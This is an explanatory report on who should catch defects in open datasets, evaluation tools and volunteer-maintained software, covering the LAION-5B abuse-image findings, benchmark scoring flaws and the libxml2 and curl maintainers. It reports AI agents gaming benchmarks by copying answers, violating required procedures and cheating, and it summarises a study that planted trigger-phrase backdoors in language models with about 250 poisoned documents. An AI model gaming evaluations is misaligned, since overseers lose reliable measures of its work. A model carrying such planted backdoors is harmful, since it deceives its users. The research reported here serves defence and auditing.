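In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023) reported finding 1,008 live links to confirmed or likely child sexual abuse pictures among the links. Thiel worked at the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group on online harms.

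Thiel described the search in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*. Someone outside Stanford had noticed suspicious content and couldn't get anyone to act. Thiel's team sent links from the most suspect entries to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that compares a picture's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse pictures. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which could lawfully view the matches, checked them. The team then searched for entries similar to the confirmed ones and ran those through PhotoDNA too. According to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the researchers never viewed any abuse content.

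About 30% of the links the team tried were already dead, so people may have trained models on abuse images that nobody can now count. Thiel's "gut feeling" was that the true number could be two to five times what the team found.

LAION had tried to keep such pictures out by filtering the data with keywords and a machine-learning model. 404 Media reported that LAION's leaders had discussed the risk in public chats. Thiel told Hendrix that a child-protection organisation could have helped LAION remove every known abuse picture while it was assembling the dataset. If so, LAION was the least-cost avoider for known pictures, since one check before release would have protected everyone downstream.

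### The copies and models that remained

LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023 and urged users to delete their copies or clean them. LAION (2024) later complained that it learned of the findings from a journalist only a day before publication, though Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months. The complaint is reasonable, because software researchers normally warn the releaser privately before publishing, and a dataset's users need the same head start.

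Publishing a corrected dataset was harder than correcting code. If LAION had removed only the illegal links, anyone could have compared the old and new versions to get a list of links to abuse pictures. LAION matched the dataset against 16.2 million fingerprints from the Canadian centre and Britain's Internet Watch Foundation, and against others from Thiel. It found 2,236 matches and removed them along with about 65 million harmless entries. People with old copies can therefore delete everything missing from the new version without learning which links were illegal.

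The matching was possible because LAION had recorded a fingerprint of every picture in early 2023 to stop attackers from replacing the picture behind a link.

LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound and says many of those links are probably dead. The number is an upper bound only on exact matches with files the partners had already listed. Exact matching misses pictures that no one has reported, and it can miss altered copies of listed ones, because changing a single pixel gives a file a new exact fingerprint.

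Some copies stayed in circulation. The *LAION* page of Unity, a university computing cluster, lists part of the dataset with a download date of 22 December 2023, three days after the withdrawal. That copy is in a format for arrays of numbers, so it may not contain the links.

The developers of the image generator Stable Diffusion had trained it on parts of LAION-5B, and Thiel estimated that other people had built thousands of models on version 1.5 alone. Thiel thought most of the harm came from these models, which could generate new abuse pictures. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that the company Runway removed an older version of Stable Diffusion from Hugging Face in August 2024, eight months after the Stanford report. Runway described this as a planned retirement of unmaintained models. Cesarano and Monperrus note that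 nobody could list all the generators derived from the dataset.

Withdrawing a model is easier when one company holds every copy. BTW Media reports that in 2026 the company Clarifai deleted about 3 million photos it had received from the dating site OkCupid in 2014, along with the facial-recognition models it had trained on them. It did so only after the US Federal Trade Commission investigated.

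### Later withdrawals

NudeNet, a collection of more than 700,000 pictures for training nudity detectors, had been available for download since June 2019. In 2025, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* reported nearly 680 pictures in it that were known or suspected abuse material or otherwise harmful to children. The centre had the dataset removed from the site that distributed it. By then, more than 250 academic works had cited or used NudeNet, or used a classifier trained on it. Of 50 that the centre examined, 13 had used the pictures and 29 the classifier, so removing the pictures did not address the more common use, that of the classifier.

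Two datasets on Kaggle, Google's site for sharing data, had bad labels. One contained photos of children's faces labeled autistic or non-autistic. Its creator had taken the photos from websites about autism, without verified diagnoses. The Transmitter reported that the publisher Springer Nature had retracted five papers based on the dataset and planned to retract 33 more. Kaggle took the dataset down, but For Better Science (2026), a commentator's blog, reports that the creator then shared it elsewhere and other users uploaded copies, including one enlarged to 3,374 pictures.

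The other dataset supposedly showed people who had had a stroke. Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement* (2026) found that the dataset included celebrities and people with Bell's palsy, a facial paralysis with a different cause. Adrian Barnett, a critic of the dataset, told Kaggle that it was "scientific nonsense". Kaggle left it up, then removed it months later over a copyright complaint.

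Researchers could have caught the stroke dataset's faults, such as photos of film stars, by opening the folder. Barnett said in Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes* (2026), "There's no reason that this should have been used given basic checks." Anyone who trains a medical model on such data shares responsibility with whoever released it.

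### Why buyers can't search for abuse pictures themselves

A buyer who searches a dataset for child sexual abuse images may commit a crime. The UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) says that possessing such images is illegal, including AI-generated ones. According to the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*, the Internet Watch Foundation is one of only a few organisations in the world licensed to search for them. The Act lets ministers authorise others to test whether AI models can produce these images, but this doesn't help a company with a suspect dataset.

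People who download an open dataset can get into trouble for its contents even if they haven't inspected it. 404 Media's *A Developer Accidentally Found CSAM in AI Data* describes an app developer who uploaded the NudeNet dataset to Google Drive without knowing it contained child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Google suspended the developer's accounts for months. The developer's report to a child-safety organisation eventually led to the dataset's removal.

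The lawful method is to compare fingerprints of the dataset's pictures with an authorised body's list. This requires access to the list and misses any picture that isn't on it. Large companies can do this. The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026) reports that Amazon scanned the training data it had obtained from outside sources and removed the matches before training. Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic also said they scan theirs.

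Amazon's experience shows why a buyer's check may not help anyone else. In 2025, the US clearinghouse for reports of child sexual abuse material received more than a million connected with AI, most of them from Amazon. Amazon had set its scanner to match loosely, so a high percentage were false alarms. It also couldn't say where the files came from, so the clearinghouse couldn't trace them or get them taken down. Pfefferkorn adds in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that the reports included neither the file nor its fingerprint. Amazon may have protected its own models, but other companies could still collect the same pictures from the same places.

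### How few poisoned documents it takes

Poisoning means planting material in training data to change how a model behaves. Researchers had generally assumed that an attacker needs to control a certain percentage of the data, so large models would be harder to poison because they train on more data.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions, trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. Larger models got proportionally more text, up to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, meant to make the model write gibberish whenever a certain trigger phrase appeared. They trained each combination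 three times.

The attack worked on models of every size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training text. The team found the same pattern when it fine-tuned existing models to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. The number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share, even when the clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000.

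The study has important limits. Gibberish is a simple behaviour to plant, and a more complicated one might take more documents. The researchers didn't test whether the effect of poisoning early in training would survive the later training that makes a model helpful and safe. In a related experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect. They also studied only language models, so the figure of 250 may be far too high or too low for a model that detects people in pictures.

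If the number of bad items stays roughly constant as datasets grow, spot checks become less useful. The table shows how many randomly chosen items a reviewer would have to open for a 95% chance of including at least one bad one. The text row assumes documents of 1,000 tokens. The warehouse row uses the size of LOCO, the logistics dataset from Munich, and assumes that an attacker planted 250 pictures.

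| Dataset | Items | Bad items | Random sample needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse pictures | 38,000 | 250 (assumed) | about 450 |
| NudeNet | 700,000 | 680 | about 3,100 |
| Text for the largest poisoned model | 260 million (assumed) | 250 | about 3.1 million |
| LAION-5B | 5.85 billion | 2,236 | about 7.8 million |

Checking the LAION-5B sample at two seconds per picture would take one person more than two years of full-time work and would probably find about three of the 2,236 links. The reviewer would then know only that the dataset had a problem. For the two datasets with abuse pictures, the figures are only illustrative, because searching by eye could be illegal.

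Checking a sample also helps only if the reviewer recognises a bad item, and a planted picture may look ordinary. Testing the finished model may not help either, since Souly and colleagues' poisoned models behaved normally without the trigger. For a very large dataset, knowing who could have added material is therefore more useful than opening a few thousand files. A university that takes all its own photographs gives outsiders far fewer opportunities to plant one than a university that collects them from the web.

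### Which remedies catch which defects

**Documentation** usually means a datasheet, which describes where the data came from, how the releaser collected and labelled it, and what it is for. Writing one takes the releaser little effort, and the releaser may be the only one with the information. Dominy, in *Data Governance Lessons From an Unvalidated Dataset*, suggests that enforced systems for recording where data came from could keep bad data out of research. Enforcement matters because the autism dataset's description listed websites as the source of its photos, and dozens of research teams used them anyway. A datasheet also can't include what its author doesn't know. LAION published an account of its filters in 2021, but readers couldn't tell from it how much the filters had missed.

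**Fixed versions with checksums** let a buyer prove which data it used. A checksum is a fingerprint of a file, and tools such as DVC and lakeFS can preserve a dataset as it was on a given day. Checksums reveal any change to the pictures after the releaser has recorded them. They don't protect against pictures that were bad from the start, which also have valid checksums. LAION's fingerprints became useful against abuse pictures only once child-protection bodies supplied lists to compare them with.

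An **AI bill of materials** extends an SBOM to models and datasets. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2025) describes how more than 90 contributors added both to SPDX, a widely used SBOM format, in a version released in April 2024. That version has 18 fields for datasets, for details such as origin, intended use, known biases and sensitive data. Only six are compulsory, because the group wanted a standard that companies would adopt.

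Such a list would have been most useful after the Stanford report, when companies needed to know which of their models depended on LAION-5B. It would also help the robot company if it started from a model that someone else had trained on web pictures, because the company would then depend on a dataset it had never downloaded. But if anyone in the chain leaves the dataset out, later users can't tell from the list that they depend on it. Rajbahadur and colleagues tested the format against regulations, ten practitioners' opinions and one company's needs. These tests show that the format can hold the right information, but not that people will fill it in accurately.

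**Screening by hosts** is the best remedy for known abuse pictures. A host that stores the files can check them all against an authorised list once for every user. If NudeNet's distributor had done so, the dataset might not have stayed online for six years. LAION-5B is harder to screen because it contains only links, so a host would have to fetch billions of pictures. At PhotoDNA's default limit of five requests a second, checking every link would take about 37 years, though a host could arrange a faster service.

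Hosts are worse at judging quality, as Kaggle's handling of the stroke dataset suggests. They could still show credible complaints on a dataset's page and require uploaders to state where the labels came from, without having to settle every scientific dispute.

The **AI Act's data duties** leave the final decision to the robot company, which must make sure that its data are representative. That is sensible for coverage, because only the company knows where the robot will work. But the company can't lawfully inspect child abuse images, so making it responsible for them is realistic only if child-protection bodies share their lists with smaller companies. LAION has proposed widening this kind of access for researchers.

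### Who is missing from the robot's pictures

The robot's dataset has 38,000 pictures, few enough for one person to look at them all. At ten seconds each, that would take less than three weeks. The reviewer could correct labels and count how many people are standing, crouching, partly hidden or far from the camera.

Suppose the count comes to 9,000 people standing, 40 crouching and none in the hooded coats that cold-store workers wear. The university did nothing wrong, since it may have photographed two ordinary warehouses in summer, but it should say so in the datasheet, which would take a few minutes. The robot company then has to decide whether the gaps matter, which they do if it sells to frozen-food warehouses.

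An average score can hide such a gap. If the test pictures have the same mix of people, a detector that misses everyone who is crouching can still find 99.6% of the people. The company therefore needs its own pictures of crouching workers and separate results for them. If the detector finds all 60 crouching workers in a test, its true miss rate for them could still be as high as about 5%. If it finds all 300 in a larger test, that limit falls to about 1%, provided the pictures show different people in different places.

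A shared fund could pay the university to photograph common postures and clothing missing from its dataset, but each company would still have to add pictures from its own customers' sites.

The company also needs a plan in case pictures are withdrawn from the dataset, for example because a worker shown in them objects to their use. If it has recorded which version of the dataset it used to train each detector, it can remove those pictures, retrain and retest the detector, and update its robots. A company that controls its own models, as Clarifai did, can practically do this, but only if someone tells it about the withdrawal. When Retraction Watch asked Kaggle how it informs a dataset's users of a removal, Kaggle did not address the question.

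## Who can check an open evaluation tool

Pictures of crouching workers help the robot company only if it scores the detector on them correctly. An evaluation tool can't injure anyone itself, but if it gives a falsely good score, the company loses the warning that would have kept the robot off the market.

### The parts of an evaluation

An evaluation has four parts. The tasks are what the model has to do, such as finding the people in a set of test pictures. The answer key holds the right answers, in this case the boxes that human labellers drew around each person. The scoring code compares the model's answers with the key and calculates a score. The harness is the program that gives the model each task and collects its answers. It also controls what the model can see and remember, and how long it may take. A benchmark is a published set of tasks with a key and a scoring method.

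An error in any part can let a dangerous detector pass.

| Part | Example of an error | Why the detector passes |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Nobody in the test pictures is crouching | The detector never has to find a crouching person |
| Answer key | The labellers overlooked people in dark corners | The detector overlooks the same people and loses no marks |
| Scoring code | A box that barely touches a person counts as a find | A box around a nearby pallet can count as a worker |
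| Harness | The detector gets sharp pictures and unlimited time | It scores well under conditions that the moving robot can't provide |

Some scoring rules are deliberate but would be errors in a safety test. The usual scoring code for COCO, a large collection of labelled pictures, does not penalise a detector for missing people whom the labels mark as part of a crowd. That is reasonable for comparing research models, but a company that hadn't read the rule could overestimate how well its robot detects groups of people.

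### A scoring error of 1.5 points

Suppose the company won't sell a robot whose detector finds fewer than 99% of people. Its test pictures contain 10,000 labelled people, and the detector finds 9,800 of them, or 98%. But the evaluation tool has a bug that makes it skip pictures where the detector marked nobody, and 150 of the 200 missed people are in those pictures. The tool therefore counts only 9,850 people and reports that the detector found 99.5% of them, so the company puts the robot on sale.

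The detector misses four times as many people as the company expects, 20 of every 1,000 in the robot's path instead of 5, even though the two scores look close. The bug also hides the most dangerous misses. When the detector misses one of two people standing together, the robot may still brake for the other, but when it misses someone alone in an aisle, nothing triggers the robot to brake.

An engineer could find the bug by comparing the tool's count of 9,850 people with the 10,000 listed in the labels, if the tool prints its count. Testing on more pictures would not help, because the tool would skip the same kind of picture again. If nobody notices the bug, every company that uses the same version may have inflated scores.

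### One model, two harnesses

Changing the harness can change a score more than a new model does. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of puzzle games without instructions, run by the ARC Prize foundation. In November 2026, the foundation verified that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a harness adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard harness. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the foundation's announcement in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

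An earlier version, GPT-6 Astra, had shown a similar gap in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 99.9% with the adapted harness and 62.7% with the standard one. It explains that under the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The adapted harness also preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. At medium effort, the gap was about 60 points.

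OpenAI had complained about the standard harness before that. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports the effect of the same two features on GPT-5.6. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.33% to 95.35% without changing its weights. Their harness made the model write each game's rules as a program and test that program against what happened in the game. Some of the gain may have come from second attempts, because the researchers reran low-scoring games at a higher effort setting and kept the better result.

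Astra's AGI score describes the model and the harness together, since no harness could have solved the games without a capable model. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) instead credits the harness. Which harness to use depends on the purpose of the test. A standard one makes it easier to compare models from different companies. The strongest one available is better for finding out the worst that a model could do, since a weak one can hide a dangerous ability.

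The robot company needs the harness closest to its product, with the robot's own camera settings, serving library and time limit, and no institute can build one like that for every customer. Such a harness would reveal the kind of mismatches that lowered one detector's score by more than 10 points in the *SysNoise* tests.

### Passing without doing the task

Most recent audits examine benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that use software to carry out tasks. The audits show what kinds of error remain in evaluation tools even when many people use them, but the robot company can't learn from them how often a tool misjudges a person detector.

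*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents a checklist and applies it to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had flaws in their scoring and seven had flaws in their tasks. One of the ten, τ-bench, tests how an agent handles requests from airline customers. The agent is supposed to refuse the impossible ones, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, but the scoring code counted silence as a refusal. As a result, an agent that returned nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o passed 35%. On another benchmark, SWE-Lancer, an agent could score 100% without completing any task.

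The scoring code in both the robot company's tool and τ-bench mishandles empty answers. These may be the most important answers in a safety test, but programmers often treat them as a technical nuisance and write a rule to dispose of them.

In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for shortcuts in 2,385 recorded runs from 15 benchmarks. Five sets of runs contained none. On Frontier Science, a set of research questions, 331 of 494 passing runs (67%) had used a shortcut, usually by finding the paper behind the question and copying its answer. On another benchmark, the scoring code gave full marks to an empty submission.

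For five of the benchmarks, the researchers examined only runs that already looked suspicious, so the percentages for those benchmarks are weak evidence about ordinary runs. A language model judged the runs. On 53 Frontier Science runs that the researchers also labeled themselves, it caught 29 of 38 copied answers and wrongly flagged 2 of 12 genuine ones, so the true rate on that benchmark may be higher than 67%. Four of the five clean sets came from internal tests, which are private, so agents can't look up the answers and outsiders can't check the tests.

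An agent can also get the right result in a forbidden way, which a score that counts only results would not show. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) cites work by Cao, Driouich and Thomas, who found that agents violated the required procedure in 27% to 78% of reported successes.

### Failing correct work

Scoring can also be too strict. In August 2024, OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software problems, each with tests that check the repair. To choose them, OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 problems and kept the ones that seemed fair. For the next year and a half, companies used scores on the benchmark to advertise new models.

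OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second review. At least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved reliably, and 59.4% of those problems had serious flaws. For example, one test required a function whose name the problem description never mentioned, so correct repairs failed. Because OpenAI chose problems that were hard for o3, the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But it means that at least 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%, were flawed even though three experts had approved each one.

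The review also found that models scored higher because they had seen some of the tasks in training. Every leading model OpenAI tested could recite the official repair or details of the problem text for some tasks. OpenAI stopped publishing its scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

Less than five months later, in July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew that recommendation, estimating that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks were broken. AI agents supervised by researchers had counted 200 broken tasks, and human engineers had counted 249. By then, the best models' scores on the benchmark had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

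Tests of agents that operate a computer's screen and keyboard have similar faults. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, reviewed 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures and found the verdict wrong in 23 (15.3%). In 16 the agent had done the task, and in the other 7 the task was broken. One task asked for the battery level of a simulated computer that had no battery. The error rate ranged from 0 of 24 runs on one benchmark to 5 of 23 on two others.

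Dong and colleagues examined only failures, and OpenAI's first audit covered only problems that its model had trouble with, so neither could count how often a benchmark passes bad work, which is the error that matters most to a warehouse worker. A company that sells models also has more reason to look for flaws that lower its scores than for flaws that raise them. OpenAI's second audit did cover both kinds of flaw. The supervised agents found tests that would pass an incomplete repair in 4.1% of tasks, and the engineers found them in 9.4%.

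Strict scoring can also make a model look safer than it is. This happens when a test measures whether the model can do something dangerous, such as break into a computer, and its successes are marked as failures. OpenAI uses scores from such tests in decisions under its Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling severe risks. It acknowledges that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases, the arguments that a system is safe enough to release.

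### Who maintains the tools

Two of the best-known open harnesses for language models are Inspect and the Language Model Evaluation Harness. The UK government's AI Security Institute released Inspect in 2024 and develops it with public money. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that depends on grants and donations, maintains the other. Outside contributors have written many of the tests that run on both tools, so a harness's maintainers often did not write the answer key or choose the scoring rule for a given test.

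Both tools use the MIT licence, so their publishers, like NIST, give no warranty that a score is right. Universities maintain many other benchmarks, often through students who move on after publishing the paper.

Even careful maintainers can miss a discrepancy that users later find. In 2023, users noticed that the language model LLaMA-65B scored about 49% on a popular knowledge test with EleutherAI's harness and about 64% with two other versions of the same test. The harness had been comparing the model's answers in a different way, and EleutherAI changed its code to match the original test. Users found the discrepancy because they had another score to compare with. A robot company testing its own detector on its own pictures would not have one.

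Checking a benchmark thoroughly is expensive. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified needed at least 828 reviews by engineers, and the human part of the SWE-Bench Pro audit needed about 1,430. Neither a robot company nor a small non-profit could pay for that on its own, so auditing a shared benchmark is a good use of a common fund.

### What safety engineers ask of a test tool

IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related electronic systems, puts test tools in a separate class, T2, for tools whose errors can leave a defect undetected but can't create one in the finished software. Anyone who uses such a tool has to assess how much they rely on it and how it might fail, and then take precautions against those failures.

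The car standard ISO 26262 has a similar procedure for tools. A carmaker asks whether a malfunction in each tool could introduce a fault into the car or leave one undetected, and how likely someone is to notice the malfunction. If another check would almost certainly catch it, the carmaker can use the tool without further proof. Otherwise the carmaker has to qualify the tool, which means building documented confidence in it for that use by testing it, examining how its developers work, or relying on a good record of earlier use.

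Qualifying a tool differs from qualifying software that goes into a product, such as the parser, because the engineer needs to know what the tool would miss. The user is responsible for qualification in both cases. Suppliers can provide evidence, and some sell qualification kits, but only the user knows which decision depends on the result.

The robot company could qualify its evaluation tool in an afternoon or two with fake detectors whose scores it already knows:

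- A detector that marks nobody should score 0%. The faulty tool would skip every picture and crash or report no score.
- A detector that copies the answer key should score 100%. The faulty tool would get this right, so this test alone would give false comfort.
- A detector that copies the key, but marks nobody in a group of pictures containing 200 of the 10,000 people, should score 98%. The faulty tool would report 100%.

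The company should repeat these tests whenever it updates the tool. It could also have a second engineer independently write a short scoring program and compare its results with the tool's. Checks like these would also have exposed the flaw in τ-bench, since an agent that returns nothing is one of the simplest fakes to test.

Fake detectors test only the scoring code. They can't show that the labellers missed someone, because they treat the labels as correct. To find such mistakes, the company needs people to look again at a sample of the pictures, preferably including every picture where the detector and the labels disagree. A good record of earlier use is also weaker evidence than it sounds. Thousands of people had used SWE-bench Verified before OpenAI published its audit, and most of them had no reason to open the individual tests.

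The company that relies on the score is a better candidate for the duty to check the scoring code than the institute that published the tool, because the check takes little work and the company knows what it will use the score to decide. The CRA probably doesn't require the check, because the tool isn't installed on the robot, but the company would find it hard to show that its detector was accurate without checking the code.

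### What the publisher of a tool can add

The institute is still responsible for correcting the official version and warning everyone who downloaded the old one. When it fixes a scoring error, it should state in the release notes which versions were affected and whether they made scores too high or too low.

Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail" for public rankings. Publishers would report audit results, the hidden requirements in their tests, any checks for leaked answers, and a second score on a cleaner subset of tasks. Shao and colleagues also want publishers to keep the recorded runs so others can check how an agent earned its score.

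Zhu and colleagues used their checklist to correct CVE-Bench, a test of whether agents can exploit security flaws, and cut its overestimate of agents' performance by 33 percentage points. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) follows the same checklist, keeps the test data away from the agent, and uses a separate program to calculate the score. PostTrainBench, which tests whether agents can train models, publishes its auditors' rulings on 90 runs, 11 of which involved cheating. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) used those rulings to test an automatic cheating detector, which caught 10 of the 11.

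Once tasks and answers are public, they can end up in training data, as the models that recited SWE-bench repairs showed. The sensible compromise is to publish the scoring code and keep some of the tasks private. The robot company can do this easily by running an open tool on its own unpublished pictures. A buyer or an inspector would then have to trust what the company says about the pictures, unless an outside laboratory held a separate set and ran the test itself.

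The company should also save the boxes that the detector drew on every test picture, with the version of the tool that scored them. If the institute announces next year that its tool had been skipping pictures, the company can rescore the old boxes in a few minutes. It would learn that the detector in its customers' warehouses finds 98% of people, and that robots there need to be recalled or repaired.

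## How volunteer maintainers respond to pressure

An institute that publishes an evaluation tool can assign staff to correct it. The robot's file parser depends on one volunteer, who can stop at any time. Critics of new duties warn that volunteers will do just that, and point to maintainers who have resigned, refused reports or deleted their code. But those maintainers were reacting to different pressures, which the debate tends to run together:

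- **Liability** is the risk of having to pay damages or a fine.
- **Workload** is the unpaid time that questions, flaw reports and repairs take up.
- **Host rules** are conditions that a package host or similar body sets for people who publish through it.

Each pressure on maintainers needs its own remedy. Exempting maintainers from liability doesn't help someone who gets too many emails, and money may not satisfy someone who objects to a login rule.

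### libxml2 and the end of secret reports

libxml2 is a parser for XML, a text format in which some image datasets store their labels. Its story is mainly about workload. Daniel Veillard released it in 2000, and Apple, Google and Microsoft all came to use it, as Brockmeier (2025) recounts in *Libxml2's "no security embargoes" policy*. Nick Wellnhofer began contributing regularly around 2013 and eventually did most of the work.

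Wellnhofer at first funded this time with Google's rewards for finding security flaws and setting up automated tests. By July 2021 the rewards were shrinking, and Wellnhofer (2021) resigned in *Stepping down*, citing the lack of even "a minimal level of funding". A donation from Google allowed Wellnhofer to return in January 2022. Brockmeier found about $11,000 in recorded donations to the project up to June 2025, including $10,000 from Google.

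The $11,000 in donations would pay for 220 hours of work at $50 an hour, the rate Lawson uses to estimate the cost of private forks. By 2025, Wellnhofer was spending several hours a week on security reports alone. If that was four hours a week, the donations would have covered about a year of security reports and no other work on the library.

On 7 May 2025, a researcher at the security company Positive Technologies filed three reports about libxml2. In one, the researcher asked the maintainer, Wellnhofer, for a CVE number and the expected date of a fix, but didn't offer a patch. The next day, Wellnhofer announced that the project would stop keeping flaws secret.

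Researchers normally keep a flaw secret, or under embargo, until a fix is ready or a deadline passes. Under Wellnhofer's policy, libxml2 would publish security reports immediately and fix the flaws whenever someone had time, like any other bug. In June, *5 security issues disclosed in libxml2* (Coopersmith, 2025) listed five flaws that had become public this way.

Michael Catanzaro, who contributes to GNOME, the desktop project for which Veillard wrote libxml2, objected that attackers would use the published flaws. He also thought the wealthy companies relying on the library should supply maintainers. Wellnhofer replied that most of the secrecy was "just theater", and that the companies should improve the library or stop using it.

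Publishing a report of a flaw in libxml2 lets any company with engineers repair its own copy, and it may persuade some companies to help. But people who use a product that contains libxml2 usually can't repair it themselves, so they have to wait for the seller to do it while attackers read the same report.

*libxml2 Maintainer Ends Embargoed Vulnerability Reports, Citing Unsustainable Burden* (Gooding, 2025) quotes more posts in which Wellnhofer denied burning out and offered to train new maintainers, but saw no candidates. Wellnhofer's one-person company had also tried to join OpenSSF, which requires a Linux Foundation membership costing at least $10,000 a year. The fee would have used up nearly all the donations libxml2 had ever recorded.

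At least one of the companies, Apple, was changing the code. A reader called comex, commenting on Brockmeier's article, examined the copy of libxml2 that Apple publishes. Apple had started from a three-year-old version, and its changes filled a 448-kilobyte file. Some looked like security fixes, but most had no explanation, and comex doubted that a struggling maintainer could pick out the useful ones. Article 13(6) of the CRA will require manufacturers to share their fixes with maintainers, but a fix shared in a file like Apple's would save a maintainer very little work.

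### After the resignation

In September 2025, Wellnhofer resigned again in *Stepping down as libxml2 maintainer* (2025), promising only to fix newly introduced faults in the latest release until the end of the year. The post gives no reason, but the complaints in May suggest it was probably workload.

A notice in the project's repository then described libxml2 as unmaintained and said it was "foolish" to use it on untrusted data, meaning files an attacker might have written. Linuxiac's *Libxml2 Becomes Officially Unmaintained After Maintainer Steps Down* warned that the library was in so much software that replacing it was practically impossible.

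The gap lasted less than three months. Chavero (2025), in *libxml2 video about its abandonment*, announced that Chavero and Daniel Garcia Moreno had been maintaining libxml2 since 9 December. They replaced the notice with a longer text, which Momjian reproduces in *libxml2 video about its abandonment*. It says that volunteers will work on whatever interests them, and that pressuring them to fix a CVE "won't work".

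The new maintainers also accept private reports again, though they promise only their best effort. The project's public page, GNOME's *libxml2*, still advises against using the library on untrusted data and bans reports, patches and comments written with AI. The project is active again. Version 2.15.4, released on 1 September 2026, fixed memory errors and other flaws. *Vulnerabilities fixed in libxml2-2.15.4* (Bonaccorso, 2026) lists eight CVEs for them.

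libxml2 continued after its maintainer resigned, but someone is more likely to take over a library with millions of users than the robot's parser. Even a three-month gap between maintainers matters to a manufacturer, which would have to fix its own copy if someone found a serious flaw in that time.

Wellnhofer's published complaints were about time, money and the behaviour of large companies. The CRA already spares volunteers from liability, and a wider exemption would not have solved any of those problems, though lighter demands or a salary might have.

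### Maintenance terms

Brockmeier reports that Wellnhofer's new policy prompted Mike Hoye to propose that each project publish a file of maintenance terms next to its code, on the principle that "access to code is no promise of access to people". Under Hoye's sample text, a project makes no commitment about how soon anyone will reply or when it will disclose a flaw, however urgent the person asking thinks the matter is.

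Maintainers can already refuse requests, but many find it hard. Ariadne Conill, a long-time open-source contributor, said maintainers lack the "psychological safety" to say no, because a refusal might hurt the project. Hoye imagined someone from Apple or Amazon telling a maintainer to drop everything because of an emergency. A maintainer who has published terms can point to them and keep a personal commitment, such as attending their child's recital.

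The terms would change little in law, since the licence already provides the software "as is". They are meant to reduce maintainers' workload, and would do so only if companies read them and stopped sending requests. They could also help the robot company. If the parser's author had published such terms, the company would have known before choosing the parser that it had to be able to repair the code alone. That benefit would shrink if every project copied the same text, because companies could no longer tell which maintainers usually answer.

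### A questionnaire for curl

curl transfers data over networks, and its developers estimate that it has about 30 billion installations. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, works on it full-time with income from support contracts. curl is therefore not a case of unpaid work, at least for Stenberg, but it gets the same demands as volunteer projects.

In July 2025, a Fortune 500 company sent Stenberg nine questions about libcurl, the library version of curl, and asked for answers within two weeks. It said it needed them to comply with the CRA. Stenberg writes in *Cybersecurity Risk Assessment Request* (2025) that he had no contract with the company and had never heard from it before. The version it asked about was more than two and a half years old, and most of the answers were already public. Stenberg offered to answer everything once the company bought a support contract.

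The CRA prompted this email, but the pressure it put on Stenberg was extra work. The law requires manufacturers to check their components, but it doesn't require maintainers to fill in manufacturers' forms, so he could refuse and risk only losing a customer.

In a later post, Stenberg, writing as bagder, complained that the company had sent the same questions to libssh2, another networking library, followed by a "gentle reminder". The company had not accepted the offer of a contract.

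In September 2025, Stenberg turned the reply into a general offer. In *CRA compliant curl*, he promises paying customers versions of curl that comply with the Act, and notes that the curl project itself is not a manufacturer. Depierre wanted this kind of paid arrangement. On the Commission's reading of the Act, whoever sells such a version may well be its manufacturer, with duties that don't apply to the free edition.

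The offer depends on companies being willing to pay, and many are not. Apple has shipped curl in its operating systems for 25 years but has never sponsored the project or bought support, according to Stenberg (2026) in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*. Companies may also ask maintainers to fix problems that only the software's seller can fix. On the same page, Stenberg describes a meeting with a large American power company that wanted help updating an old libcurl file on its Windows computers. Stenberg couldn't help because an unknown program had installed the file, and only whoever built that copy could replace it safely.

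### When the reports became good

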